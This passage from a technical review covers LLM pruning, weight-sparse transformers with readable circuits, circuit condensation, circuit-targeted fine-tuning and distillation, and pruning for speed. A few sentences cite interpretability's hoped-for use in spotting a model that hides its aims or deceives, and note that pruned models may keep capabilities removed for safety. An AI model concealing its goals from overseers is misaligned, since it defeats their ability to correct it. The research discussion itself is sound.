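Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, reach a different conclusion about localisation. They pruned MLP neurons from four Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics or code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Their score for a neuron is

(mean activation on target prompts − mean activation on other prompts) / standard deviation

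where the other prompts are everyday conversation and questions about a passage. They deleted the lowest-scoring 5% to 35% of neurons from every layer. For all four models and at every level of pruning, this left the model more accurate than random pruning did, with two random draws as the baseline. When they instead deleted the highest-scoring 10%, the model lost its target skill completely, while its answers to the other prompts changed relatively little.

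This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more than others for a task. But it is compatible with the Llama result, because Siam and colleagues seem to have compared selective and random pruning only before fine-tuning. Michaud and colleagues also found that attribution beat random pruning at that stage. Siam and colleagues then fine-tuned the selectively pruned models, which recovered much of the lost performance. The 7-billion-parameter code model solved 85.4% of its test problems before pruning, 43.3% after losing 35% of its neurons, and 68.3% after fine-tuning. To settle the disagreement, they would need to fine-tune the randomly pruned models in the same way.

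A set of neurons can also be essential to a trained model without being hard to replace. Randomly removing half of Llama's neurons would delete about half of any such set, but recovery training still brought the loss back down.

Siam and colleagues report an actual speed-up. Removing 35% of a 7-billion-parameter model's neurons raised its speed from 35.8 to 42.7 tokens per second and cut its memory use from 14.3 to 10.6 GB. But these gains depend on how many neurons are removed, since deleting the same number at random would shrink the matrices just as much. A better method of scoring neurons helps only if it lets an engineer remove more of them for the same loss of accuracy.

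Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, provide some evidence that the choice of which parts to prune can still matter after retraining. They pruned Llama models using a first-order score computed on novels, grade-school maths problems or both, then retrained the models by distillation. Scores computed on the maths problems or the mixture worked best. They trained each configuration only once and had no random baseline, so it isn't clear how much their best scores improved on random pruning.

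They also found that importance rankings go out of date as pruning proceeds. When they removed 10% of the parts, the new ranking of the remaining parts had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 with the old one. When they removed 50%, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.77. Scores computed once on the intact model are therefore less reliable for deep cuts like those Michaud and colleagues made. Recomputing the scores between rounds of pruning might give attribution a more lasting advantage.

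### What the Python loss leaves out

Michaud and colleagues judged their language models only by how well they predicted tokens in Python files. Two models with the same loss on existing code may differ in how often they write programs that work. Salim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41 at 30% pruning, while its knowledge and language modelling declined more slowly. They conclude that perplexity, which is computed from the same loss, is an unreliable measure of a compressed model's quality. After Siam and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in their 7-billion-parameter maths model, it still got 68.7% of problems right, but in 99.7% of cases it repeated itself instead of ending its response properly.

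Michaud and colleagues also didn't test the pruned Llama models on anything but Python, so nobody knows how narrow they are. In the parity networks, skills that pruning seemed to remove often came back with a little training. If the same is true of Llama, a version cut down to Python might still have much of the knowledge that its makers wanted to remove for safety. The random result makes this more plausible, because a random half of the neurons retains general knowledge as readily as Python. Training only on Python might make the model forget the rest, but checking would require tests outside Python, including attempts to retrain the lost skills.

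## Transformers trained with sparse weights so that their circuits are small

Michaud and colleagues needed extra training to separate two skills that a small network had learned in overlapping neurons. To discourage such overlap from the start, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with almost every weight held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it can't easily take part in many tasks, and each task should have a small circuit that a person can read.

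In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Even so, these models take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

### Keeping weights at zero during training

The models follow the GPT-2 design and learn from Python code written by other OpenAI models. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, which amounts to magnitude pruning. The optimiser still updates every weight, and an update can make a zeroed weight large enough to replace one that was kept. Training begins with all the weights in use and usually reaches the final sparsity halfway through.

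To look for circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. Each node is much smaller than an attention head. It is one neuron, one channel (a single number) inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes, whereas the edges in Edge Pruning and ACDC have no weights of their own.

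Each node gets a trainable number τ, and the mask keeps the node when τ is positive and removes it when τ is negative. This hard switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve. Gradient descent then minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. In tests, hard concrete masks, the kind used in Edge Pruning, did no better than this simpler switch. Keeping the nodes with the highest attribution scores gave much larger circuits than learning the mask.

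The search mean-ablates the removed nodes, fixing each at its average activation over the pretraining data. An engineer could therefore delete those nodes, but the resulting model would do only one toy task. For most comparisons, the search targets the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token.

### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. For text such as `print("hello`, the model must choose between `")` and `')`. The published circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works as follows:

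1. The opening token, `("` or `('`, writes to the residual stream. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes one channel for single quotes and another for double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The other, the type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
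3. An attention head in layer 10 finds the opening quote. A head attends most to positions whose key matches the current position's query. Here the key comes from the quote detector, and the query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the quote.
4. The head copies the type classifier's value from that position to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

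An example with invented numbers shows why the words in between don't matter. Attention is proportional to the exponential of query times key. If that product is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens, the quote gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the attention. If the value is +1 or −1 at the quote, depending on the quote's type, and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95.

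The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find this circuit by following the weights, without any task examples. Other circuits are less isolated. One that counts how deeply a list is nested uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the team left further parts of the mechanism out of its description.

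The nesting circuit led to a useful prediction about when the complete model fails. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects a nested list if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. The complete model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

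### Smaller circuits, more expensive models

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this gap may come from measuring circuit size in edges. If a search keeps ten inputs and ten neurons in a dense model, up to 100 weights connect them, while the same number of nodes in a sparse model have far fewer connections.

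Circuit size also depends on model size. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. But doubling both dimensions of a weight matrix quadruples its entries, and almost all the new ones are zeros. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

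The team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and inference. As with unstructured pruning, an ordinary GPU routine multiplies the zeros too. A routine that skips them has to use the chip's general-purpose units, which on an H100 perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion on the units built for dense blocks. At these peak speeds, skipping zeros could be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the team found an advantage only below 1%.

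The sparsest models are well below that level, so better software could make them faster to run. Training is harder to speed up because choosing which zeroed weights to bring back requires computing updates for all of them. The team also argues that even purpose-built chips couldn't make sparse computation fully as efficient as dense computation, since the wiring that carries individual weights to arbitrary places takes up room that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

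On the five questions, this work used a circuit tool, but it made models more expensive instead of cheaper.

### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model is a new model, so its circuits don't directly explain any model that people already use. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention block and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into sparse-model activations and a decoder that turns them back.

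Training rewards accurate translation of activations between the sparse and dense models in both directions. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, where one model runs the early layers, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers.

The team then used the bridges to edit the dense model. In the sparse model, they measured how much the quote-type channel changes between a double-quoted and a single-quoted string. They translated this change through the decoder and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, the dense model had to write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. Editing one channel made it more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker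 than in the first test.

These results suggest that the dense model represents the quote type along a direction that the bridge can find, but they don't show that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model to act on the quote type. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. Bridges still require the compute for sparse training, which they suggest limiting by training a bridged model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

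### Does the pruning find circuits that were already there?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits for matching "he" or "she" to a name and for a simplified version of IOI. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, this held for only two of the three sparse models. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

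But the pruning also found circuits for tasks the model doesn't do. In a nonsense task, a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to remove had evidently created the behaviour, as the mask search did in random speech networks.

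Another test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model can't have relied on this shortcut, because it still chose correctly 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. However, many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that relied on it.

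Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with means, but later suspected that means would have given more faithful circuits. OpenAI's circuits use means, so they may suffer less from this problem. Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from the full model and found that the model then did badly at the task, which shows that the circuit's nodes matter in the original model. The nodes could still behave differently when the rest of the model is removed. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

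Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights in these models without looking for circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. A passing rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

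By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule. Drori's models allow the closest comparison: the figure was 9.6% for a sparse model and 1.5% for a dense one with the same architecture. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a model easier to read, although most nonzero weights still have no such rule.

### Circuit Condensation

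Sparse training affects the whole model from the beginning. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) instead further trains a finished model so that one chosen behaviour depends on fewer edges. The method freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's matrices.

Each round has four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
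2. Remove the lowest-scoring 30%, giving them values from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train the adapter so that the model's predictions through the remaining edges match the original model's.
4. Check the result on separate data. If it fails, restore the previous state and try again with half the cut, down to a minimum of 5%.

The controller accepts a cut only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of the original, both when the model runs through the circuit and when every edge is open. Perplexity on a mixed set of 320 prompts, measured with every edge open, must also rise by no more than 5%. These hard limits matter because performance often stays level for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut.

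Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those that EAP-IG found in the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The reduction was about 18-fold on IOI and repeated patterns, but only 2.7-fold on docstrings. Excluding the two Gemma models, where the perplexity limit rarely stopped a cut, lowers the overall average to 5.8.

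Repeating the search without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times as large, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model. Removing edges in random order rather than by rank typically made the circuits 50 times as large. In contrast, random pruning did as well as attribution when Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama to predict Python, possibly because the tasks these circuits perform depend on a few connections, while predicting Python uses much of the model.

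Proving that no smaller part of a circuit is enough means trying every subset of its edges, which is practical only for small circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, which a computer can check quickly. A circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Senthil Kumar checked every subset of edges in 19 condensed circuits and found that 11 had no unnecessary edges and seven of the other eight had only one to three. None of the matching circuits from the unchanged models was small enough to test this way.

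Removing edges in pairs is less demanding, since 13 edges make only 78 pairs. In all 48 circuits tested, even those with only three edges, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects.

A condensed circuit explains the adapted model, which may work differently from the original. The two models seem close, though, since the circuit gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and nearly all its edges already ranked highly in the original. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which Wang and colleagues had already described.

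Condensation doesn't make inference more efficient. All the original weights remain, along with the adapter, and the controller requires the complete model to keep its other abilities. Running the circuit alone also requires values from a second, corrupted prompt. The adapted models are somewhat worse at general language too. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell by 5 to 7 points.

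Condensation speeds up later analysis. In one comparison on GPT-2, it cut the time needed to test edges one at a time from 137 seconds to 38. Even the shortest condensation run took about 20 minutes, so a researcher would have to repeat this analysis about a dozen times to make up that time.

### Whether sparse training is worth its cost

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for understanding models completely, even when rougher methods give quicker results. He compares rough methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He hopes to use full understanding to distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model may be hiding its aims. He also expects an alignment method to last longer if people know why it works.

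On this view, a sparse model doesn't need to be useful as a product. Gao proposes building an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and using the lessons from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. The paper by Gao and colleagues also mentions GPT-3 as a goal, in the hope that the same kinds of circuits recur in dense frontier models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the training expense "a terrible cost", but values weight sparsity as a simple way to guarantee that a model's parts have few interactions.

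In reply to Gao's post on ambitious interpretability, one reader doubted that complete understanding is possible, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't solve this, since a fully reliable answer also requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more practical version of the problem in a comment on the announcement by leogao (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. He asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviours would produce huge circuits, which people might need automated tools to interpret, and that some behaviours may have no simple description.

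Methods that need less compute may also weaken the case for training sparse models from scratch. Condensation works on existing models, though only for one narrow behaviour at a time. Senthil Kumar also cites work that used further training to make the attention connections of existing models sparse, which made circuits up to 97 times smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and uses these neurons to trace circuits. If that result holds widely, researchers could trace many circuits in dense models without sparse training.

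## Training only the circuit: mathematics accuracy and distillation

Circuit Condensation changes a model's weights to make one behaviour easier to explain, which slightly reduces the model's general ability. Other researchers use circuits in training to raise a model's accuracy. They find the components that matter for a task, train the weights in those components and freeze the rest. Unlike pruning, this deletes nothing, so the trained model is as large and as slow as the original. Any benefit must therefore be higher accuracy, training that uses fewer resources or less harm to the model's other skills.

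*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach raised accuracy on grade-school maths by up to 11.4 percentage points while changing 1.59% of a model's components. The largest gain was in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which went from 41.1% to 52.5%.

### Where a solution goes wrong

On a task like IOI, the answer is a single token, so researchers know where in the text to look for the circuit. A maths solution has dozens of tokens, most of which don't affect whether the answer is correct. Prakash and colleagues therefore look for the pivotal token, the one that turns a correct solution into a wrong one or vice versa.

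They take problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by turning school maths problems into templates and filling in different names and numbers. They generate two solutions to each problem, one with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and one with random sampling. They keep the pairs in which only one solution is right.

The simplest choice is the first token at which the two solutions differ. In a problem about 67 fourth graders, however, that is a comma in one solution and a full stop in the other, which doesn't affect the answer. A better method, called branching, tests each token:

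1. Give the model the first token of the sampled solution, let it finish greedily and check the final answer.
2. Add the next token of the sampled solution and repeat.
3. Stop when the final answer flips. The token just added is the pivotal one.

In the example, the wrong solution reaches "6 girls were absent, but" and continues with "no". When the model continues from "but", it can still solve the problem, and its next word would be "the". When it continues from "no", it gets the problem wrong. The resulting training example consists of the text up to "but", the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no".

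### A mask that amplifies

The next step learns a mask over each attention head's query, key and value matrices and over every MLP neuron. If a component normally outputs h, then under mask value m it outputs

2·m·h + (1 − m)·h = (1 + m)·h

A value of 1 doubles the output and a value of 0 leaves it alone, whereas a 0 in a pruning mask would remove the component. With the weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

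−(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

This selects components that, when amplified, push the model towards the right token. Prakash and colleagues call the result a circuit, but they don't test whether these components can do the task alone, as a faithfulness test would. Finally, they train the weights of the selected components for 50 steps to widen the same logit gap, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of problems.

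The method changed 1.59% of components in one model and less than half a percent in the other three, although the abstract presents 1.59% as the minimum ("as little as"). The 1.59% figure makes the change sound smaller than it is, because nearly all the components are single neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask typically selected about 180 of the 208 query heads, more than half of the key and value heads, and about 4,000 of the 240,000 neurons. Based on the model's published dimensions, those components hold roughly 8% of its parameters.

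### What the mask contributes

Prakash and colleagues also ran the same training without the mask, so every component could change. Their other baseline is LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank adapter. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic with pivotal tokens found by branching.

| Model | Original | With mask | Without mask | LoRA | Components in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
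| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

The average gain is 7.2 points with the mask, 7.5 without it and 6.8 with LoRA. On the model that produced the headline figure, LoRA gained 16.8 points. Masked and unmasked training differ by about as much as repeated runs do, so training only the circuit doesn't measurably improve accuracy. The choice of token matters more, since the average gain with the mask fell to 3.2 points when Prakash and colleagues used the first differing token instead of branching. Branching compares only the model's answers, so it doesn't require examining the model's internals.

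Training without the mask amounts to full fine-tuning on the same examples, so it is a good control for the mask's effect. Prakash and colleagues didn't train an equal number of randomly chosen components or run ordinary full fine-tuning on worked solutions.

The comparison with LoRA is less controlled. LoRA trained on between 676 and 2,028 complete problems, while the masked method used between 512 and 1,244 pivotal tokens. Prakash and colleagues argue that the smaller set would have undertrained LoRA, and that finding the tokens is part of their own method. LoRA's results also varied widely with the learning rate, ranging on Gemma-2-9B from 85.0% down to 60.1%, far below the original model. The table shows the rate that scored best on the test problems, which favours LoRA, but such large variation suggests that its training recipe suited these models poorly. Prakash and colleagues give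 no compute figures for any of the methods, but branching requires many completions for every problem, a step LoRA doesn't need.

### Familiar problems and other skills

The test problems cover all 100 templates. For training, Prakash and colleagues used different versions of the problems, and only from templates on which the model scored below 80%. This left 26 to 78 templates, depending on the model. Each model therefore practised the kinds of test problem where it had the most room to improve, and the gains don't show that it could solve new kinds. Scores on the science and maths subjects of MMLU changed by between −0.1 and +0.8 points, so there is little sign of a broader improvement in mathematics.

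Masked training did little harm outside mathematics. On the humanities subjects of MMLU, no model's score changed by more than 0.2 points. Changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.0 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and from −0.3 to +0.1 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Unmasked training was just as safe, with no drop larger than 0.6 points on any of these tests, while LoRA's worst drop was 2.0 points. The mask seemed to protect scores mainly with the cruder choice of token, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA after unmasked training and 0.4 after masked training.

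Prakash and colleagues published their code, which makes the result easy to check. The 2026 studies of circuit-selected training discussed below use other methods and tasks, so they don't reproduce that result.

### Copying a circuit from a larger model

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns only from its teacher's outputs. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) also train some of the student's attention heads to respond to prompts as the teacher's do. Their students are pretrained Llama models, unlike the randomly initialized students that did much worse than pruned models in the Python experiments.

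The main experiment uses a teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 1 billion. The task is entity tracking, in which a passage puts a different object in each of seven boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. Earlier research had found that training on arithmetic strengthens a model's existing circuit for this task, so Wadhwa and colleagues first trained the teacher on arithmetic. This raised its accuracy from 73% to 85%. They then located the circuit with path patching.

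To pair the heads, they mean-ablate them one at a time in both models and record the accuracy. A student head's impact is the student's normal accuracy minus its accuracy without the head. For a teacher head they use the student's normal accuracy again, and subtract the teacher's accuracy without the head. Each student head then goes with the teacher head whose impact is closest. The student's normal accuracy appears in both terms and cancels, so the distance between two heads is simply

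|teacher's accuracy without its head − student's accuracy without its head|

This can pair heads of very different importance. The student starts at 68%. If removing one of its heads lowers accuracy by one point, to 67%, the best match is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 18 points. Measuring each model against its own starting accuracy would instead pair heads of similar importance. Even then, two heads with the same effect on accuracy could have quite different functions. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the pairing as a heuristic.

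### Comparing heads of different sizes

A head in the student outputs 64 numbers and a head in the teacher outputs 128, so their outputs don't match up entry by entry. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the two heads group the prompts. For each head, it subtracts the average output over a batch of prompts from each prompt's output, then takes the dot product of the results for every pair of prompts. This gives one table of dot products per head, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

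If a student head outputs a single number per prompt, its values over four prompts might be 1, 1, −1 and −1. A teacher head that outputs 5, 5, −5 and −5 groups the prompts the same way, so the CKA between the two heads is 1. If the teacher head instead outputs 5, −5, 5 and −5, it groups them differently, and the CKA is 0.

The training loss is

error on the teacher's answers + 0.5 · (sum over paired heads of 1 − CKA)

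Training changes only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of its heads, depending on the task and the student. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the experiment on a theory-of-mind task, in which the model must infer what a character believes from what the character has seen. The table gives the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter student.

| Training signal | Weights trained | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
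|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 68% | 55% |
| Teacher's answers | all | 75% | 60% |
| Teacher's full output probabilities | all | 76% | 61% |
| Teacher's answers | circuit heads | 73% | 59% |
| Answers and CKA between whole layers | circuit heads | 74% | 59% |
| Answers and CKA between randomly paired heads | circuit heads | 58% | 49% |
| Answers and CKA between matched heads | circuit heads | 77% | 64% |

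Circuit distillation beats both kinds of ordinary distillation, by one or two points on entity tracking and by three or four on theory of mind. With a 3-billion-parameter student, it leads by four points on entity tracking and two on theory of mind. The differences from training on the teacher's answers are statistically significant, but Wadhwa and colleagues don't report a test against training on the full probabilities, the method that comes closest on entity tracking. Their tests cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

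Randomly pairing the heads is a weak control because it trains them to match unrelated targets and leaves the student worse than before training. Aligning whole layers is a fairer comparison, and matched heads beat it by three points on entity tracking. No run trains an equal number of randomly chosen heads. When the teacher's answers were the only signal, training just the circuit heads did slightly worse than training the whole student. The benefit therefore seems to come from information about the teacher's activations rather than from training fewer weights.

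Training the students without a teacher is simpler than circuit distillation and about as accurate. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained them directly on the arithmetic data, the smaller student reached 77% on entity tracking and the larger one 83%, compared with 77% and 82% for circuit distillation.

Attention patterns are better evidence that the student came to work more like the teacher. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the correct box. The matching heads in the 1-billion-parameter student gave that object 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% after circuit distillation.

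The student runs no faster than one of the same size from ordinary distillation. Training may need fewer steps, since after 1,500 steps the larger student's error on the teacher's answers was about half as large as without CKA. But Wadhwa and colleagues don't compare total training time, which would have to include finding the circuit and ablating heads in both models. The method also requires a known circuit, access to the teacher's activations, and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

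### Circuit-selected weights against random ones

Neither paper tests whether training a circuit works better than training an equally large random part of the model. Three studies from 2026 do, and their results conflict.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, found no advantage in using circuit methods rather than random selection to choose which weights to train. They trained 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 yes/no questions about short passages. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to between 65.3% and 69.7% with weights chosen by circuit methods, compared with 65.7% to 66.7% with randomly chosen weights and 66.3% to 68.3% when they trained the whole model. Across 16 combinations of model and scoring method, including some ordinary pruning scores, the average difference from random selection was −0.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the average is so close to zero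 that any consistent advantage is probably small.

Restricting training to part of the model protected its general language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.05 before training, 12.0 to 14.1 after training only circuit-selected weights, and 14.2 to 22.0 after training all the weights. But training randomly selected weights gave 11.7 to 13.9, so the protection came from freezing 70% of the model, regardless of which weights were frozen.

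The same choice mattered a lot when Seth and colleagues pruned the model instead. After losing 30% of its heads and MLP blocks, the model kept 98.6% of its accuracy with the best circuit method, 50.2% with the worst and 51.9% with random selection. Pruning a component the model needs removes its function, but freezing it only stops it from improving, and the rest of the model can learn the task instead.

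Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, got the opposite result with image models. Before training, they scored each attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG, using an image with its patches shuffled as the corrupted input. They then trained only the highest-scoring components, about 15% of the model in most tests. On part of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% when they trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters.

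When the circuit method and LoRA each trained a similar share of the model for 35 epochs (passes through the data), the circuit method averaged 77.8% on six tasks and LoRA averaged 74.4%. Full fine-tuning reached 75.5%. On a larger set of 19 tasks, the circuit method's best accuracy was 73.6%, about the same as the strongest rival's 73.7%, but it took 24 epochs on average to reach its best, while the rivals took 35 to 72. The most efficient rival needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as much computation to match the circuit method's accuracy, even when the circuit method's total included scoring.

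This is a measured saving in training compute on realistic tasks, with a random baseline, and it answers more of the five questions than either method described above. The case is still modest. The main model has 86 million parameters and trains on 1,000 images per task, so a run to its best accuracy takes about a minute. The comparison with random selection covers only one dataset. The compute figures also exclude tuning the settings, which Kialy and Ben-Artzi chose separately for each task.

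The one test on a model that handles language is suggestive at best. On identifying bird species, Gemma-3-4B reached 71.3% with circuit-selected training, 68.3% with LoRA and 68.0% with full fine-tuning. Circuit-selected training updated 17% of the parameters, while LoRA trained only 0.15%. The test also has no random baseline and no measure of compute.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Any random 30% of a model may have enough capacity, whereas the choice of components could matter more at 15%. The choice may also matter differently for images and text. The scores don't seem to identify a single correct set of components. Kialy and Ben-Artzi compute them with a temporary output layer of random weights, and the sets selected using two different random layers shared only 26% to 38% of their components, but accuracy stayed stable.

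### Where a skill is and where a model can learn

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) help to separate the question of which heads perform a task from that of which heads to train. They found a circuit for judging the sentiment of Indonesian text in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then used it to adapt the model to four related languages, including Javanese and Acehnese, with 25 to 100 examples of each. The circuit has about 63 of the model's 512 heads, and they clearly matter for the task. Ablating them reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, while ablating as many random heads from outside the circuit reduced it by 14%.

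Yet training heads outside the circuit sometimes raised accuracy in the new languages just as much. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that such training uses spare capacity instead of changing the existing mechanism. But training the circuit was the most consistent way to preserve the model's performance on Indonesian and on related tasks. This differs from Seth and colleagues' finding, perhaps because Nur'aini and colleagues changed only about 2.4% of the parameters, or because they measured forgetting on specific tasks instead of general text.

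A circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks may also not be specific to one skill. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly because they contained the same MLP blocks. Training one of them would therefore change parts that many other tasks rely on.

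Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task but varied from one prompt to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of any one example's circuit, compared with 89% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Constructive Circuit Amplification avoids some of this variation by learning one mask over all its examples, although in Gemma-2-2B that mask included most of the attention heads.

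## Where measured speed-ups come from: hardware-guided pruning and retrieval heads

Engineers who want a faster model delete whole layers, heads or neurons and measure how fast the smaller model runs, usually without looking for circuits.

### Mixture of Pruners

Depth pruning deletes whole layers, which reduces the number of steps a model runs one after another. Width pruning deletes heads and neurons inside the layers, which allows finer control over what is removed. *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (Yamamoto, de Alcantara and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called Mixture of Pruners.

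At each step, the method makes two candidates from the current model. One loses a layer, and the other loses the same number of parameters from its heads and neurons. The method keeps one candidate and repeats the step until the model is small enough. A round of LoRA training then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The layer to delete is always the third from the end, because earlier studies found that late layers, except the last, tend to be redundant. The heads and neurons to delete are those with the weakest activations, in equal shares from every layer. To choose between the candidates, Yamamoto and colleagues tried three measures of closeness to the original model, as well as random choice. With 30% of LLaMA 7B removed, the three measures gave average accuracies of 59.2%, 60.7% and 60.8%. Random choice also gave 60.8%, so they used it for all their main results.

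The table shows LLaMA-2 7B on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, answering one short prompt at a time.

| Parameters removed | Time to generate 128 tokens | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.21 s | 69.0% |
| 20% | 1.82 s | 65.2% |
| 30% | 1.60 s | 61.5% |
| 40% | 1.36 s | 55.4% |

At 40% compression, latency falls by 39%. The two figures are close because a GPU serving one user reads nearly all the weights from memory for every token, and it no longer has to read the deleted ones.

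The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks because all five tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 35%. At 40% compression, the model has lost 13.6 of the 34 points that separated it from guessing. Combining depth with width scores only slightly higher than the width method alone, which scored 61.0% at 30% compression and 53.1% at 40%. Most of the scores for the other competing methods come from those methods' own papers, so their recovery training may have differed.

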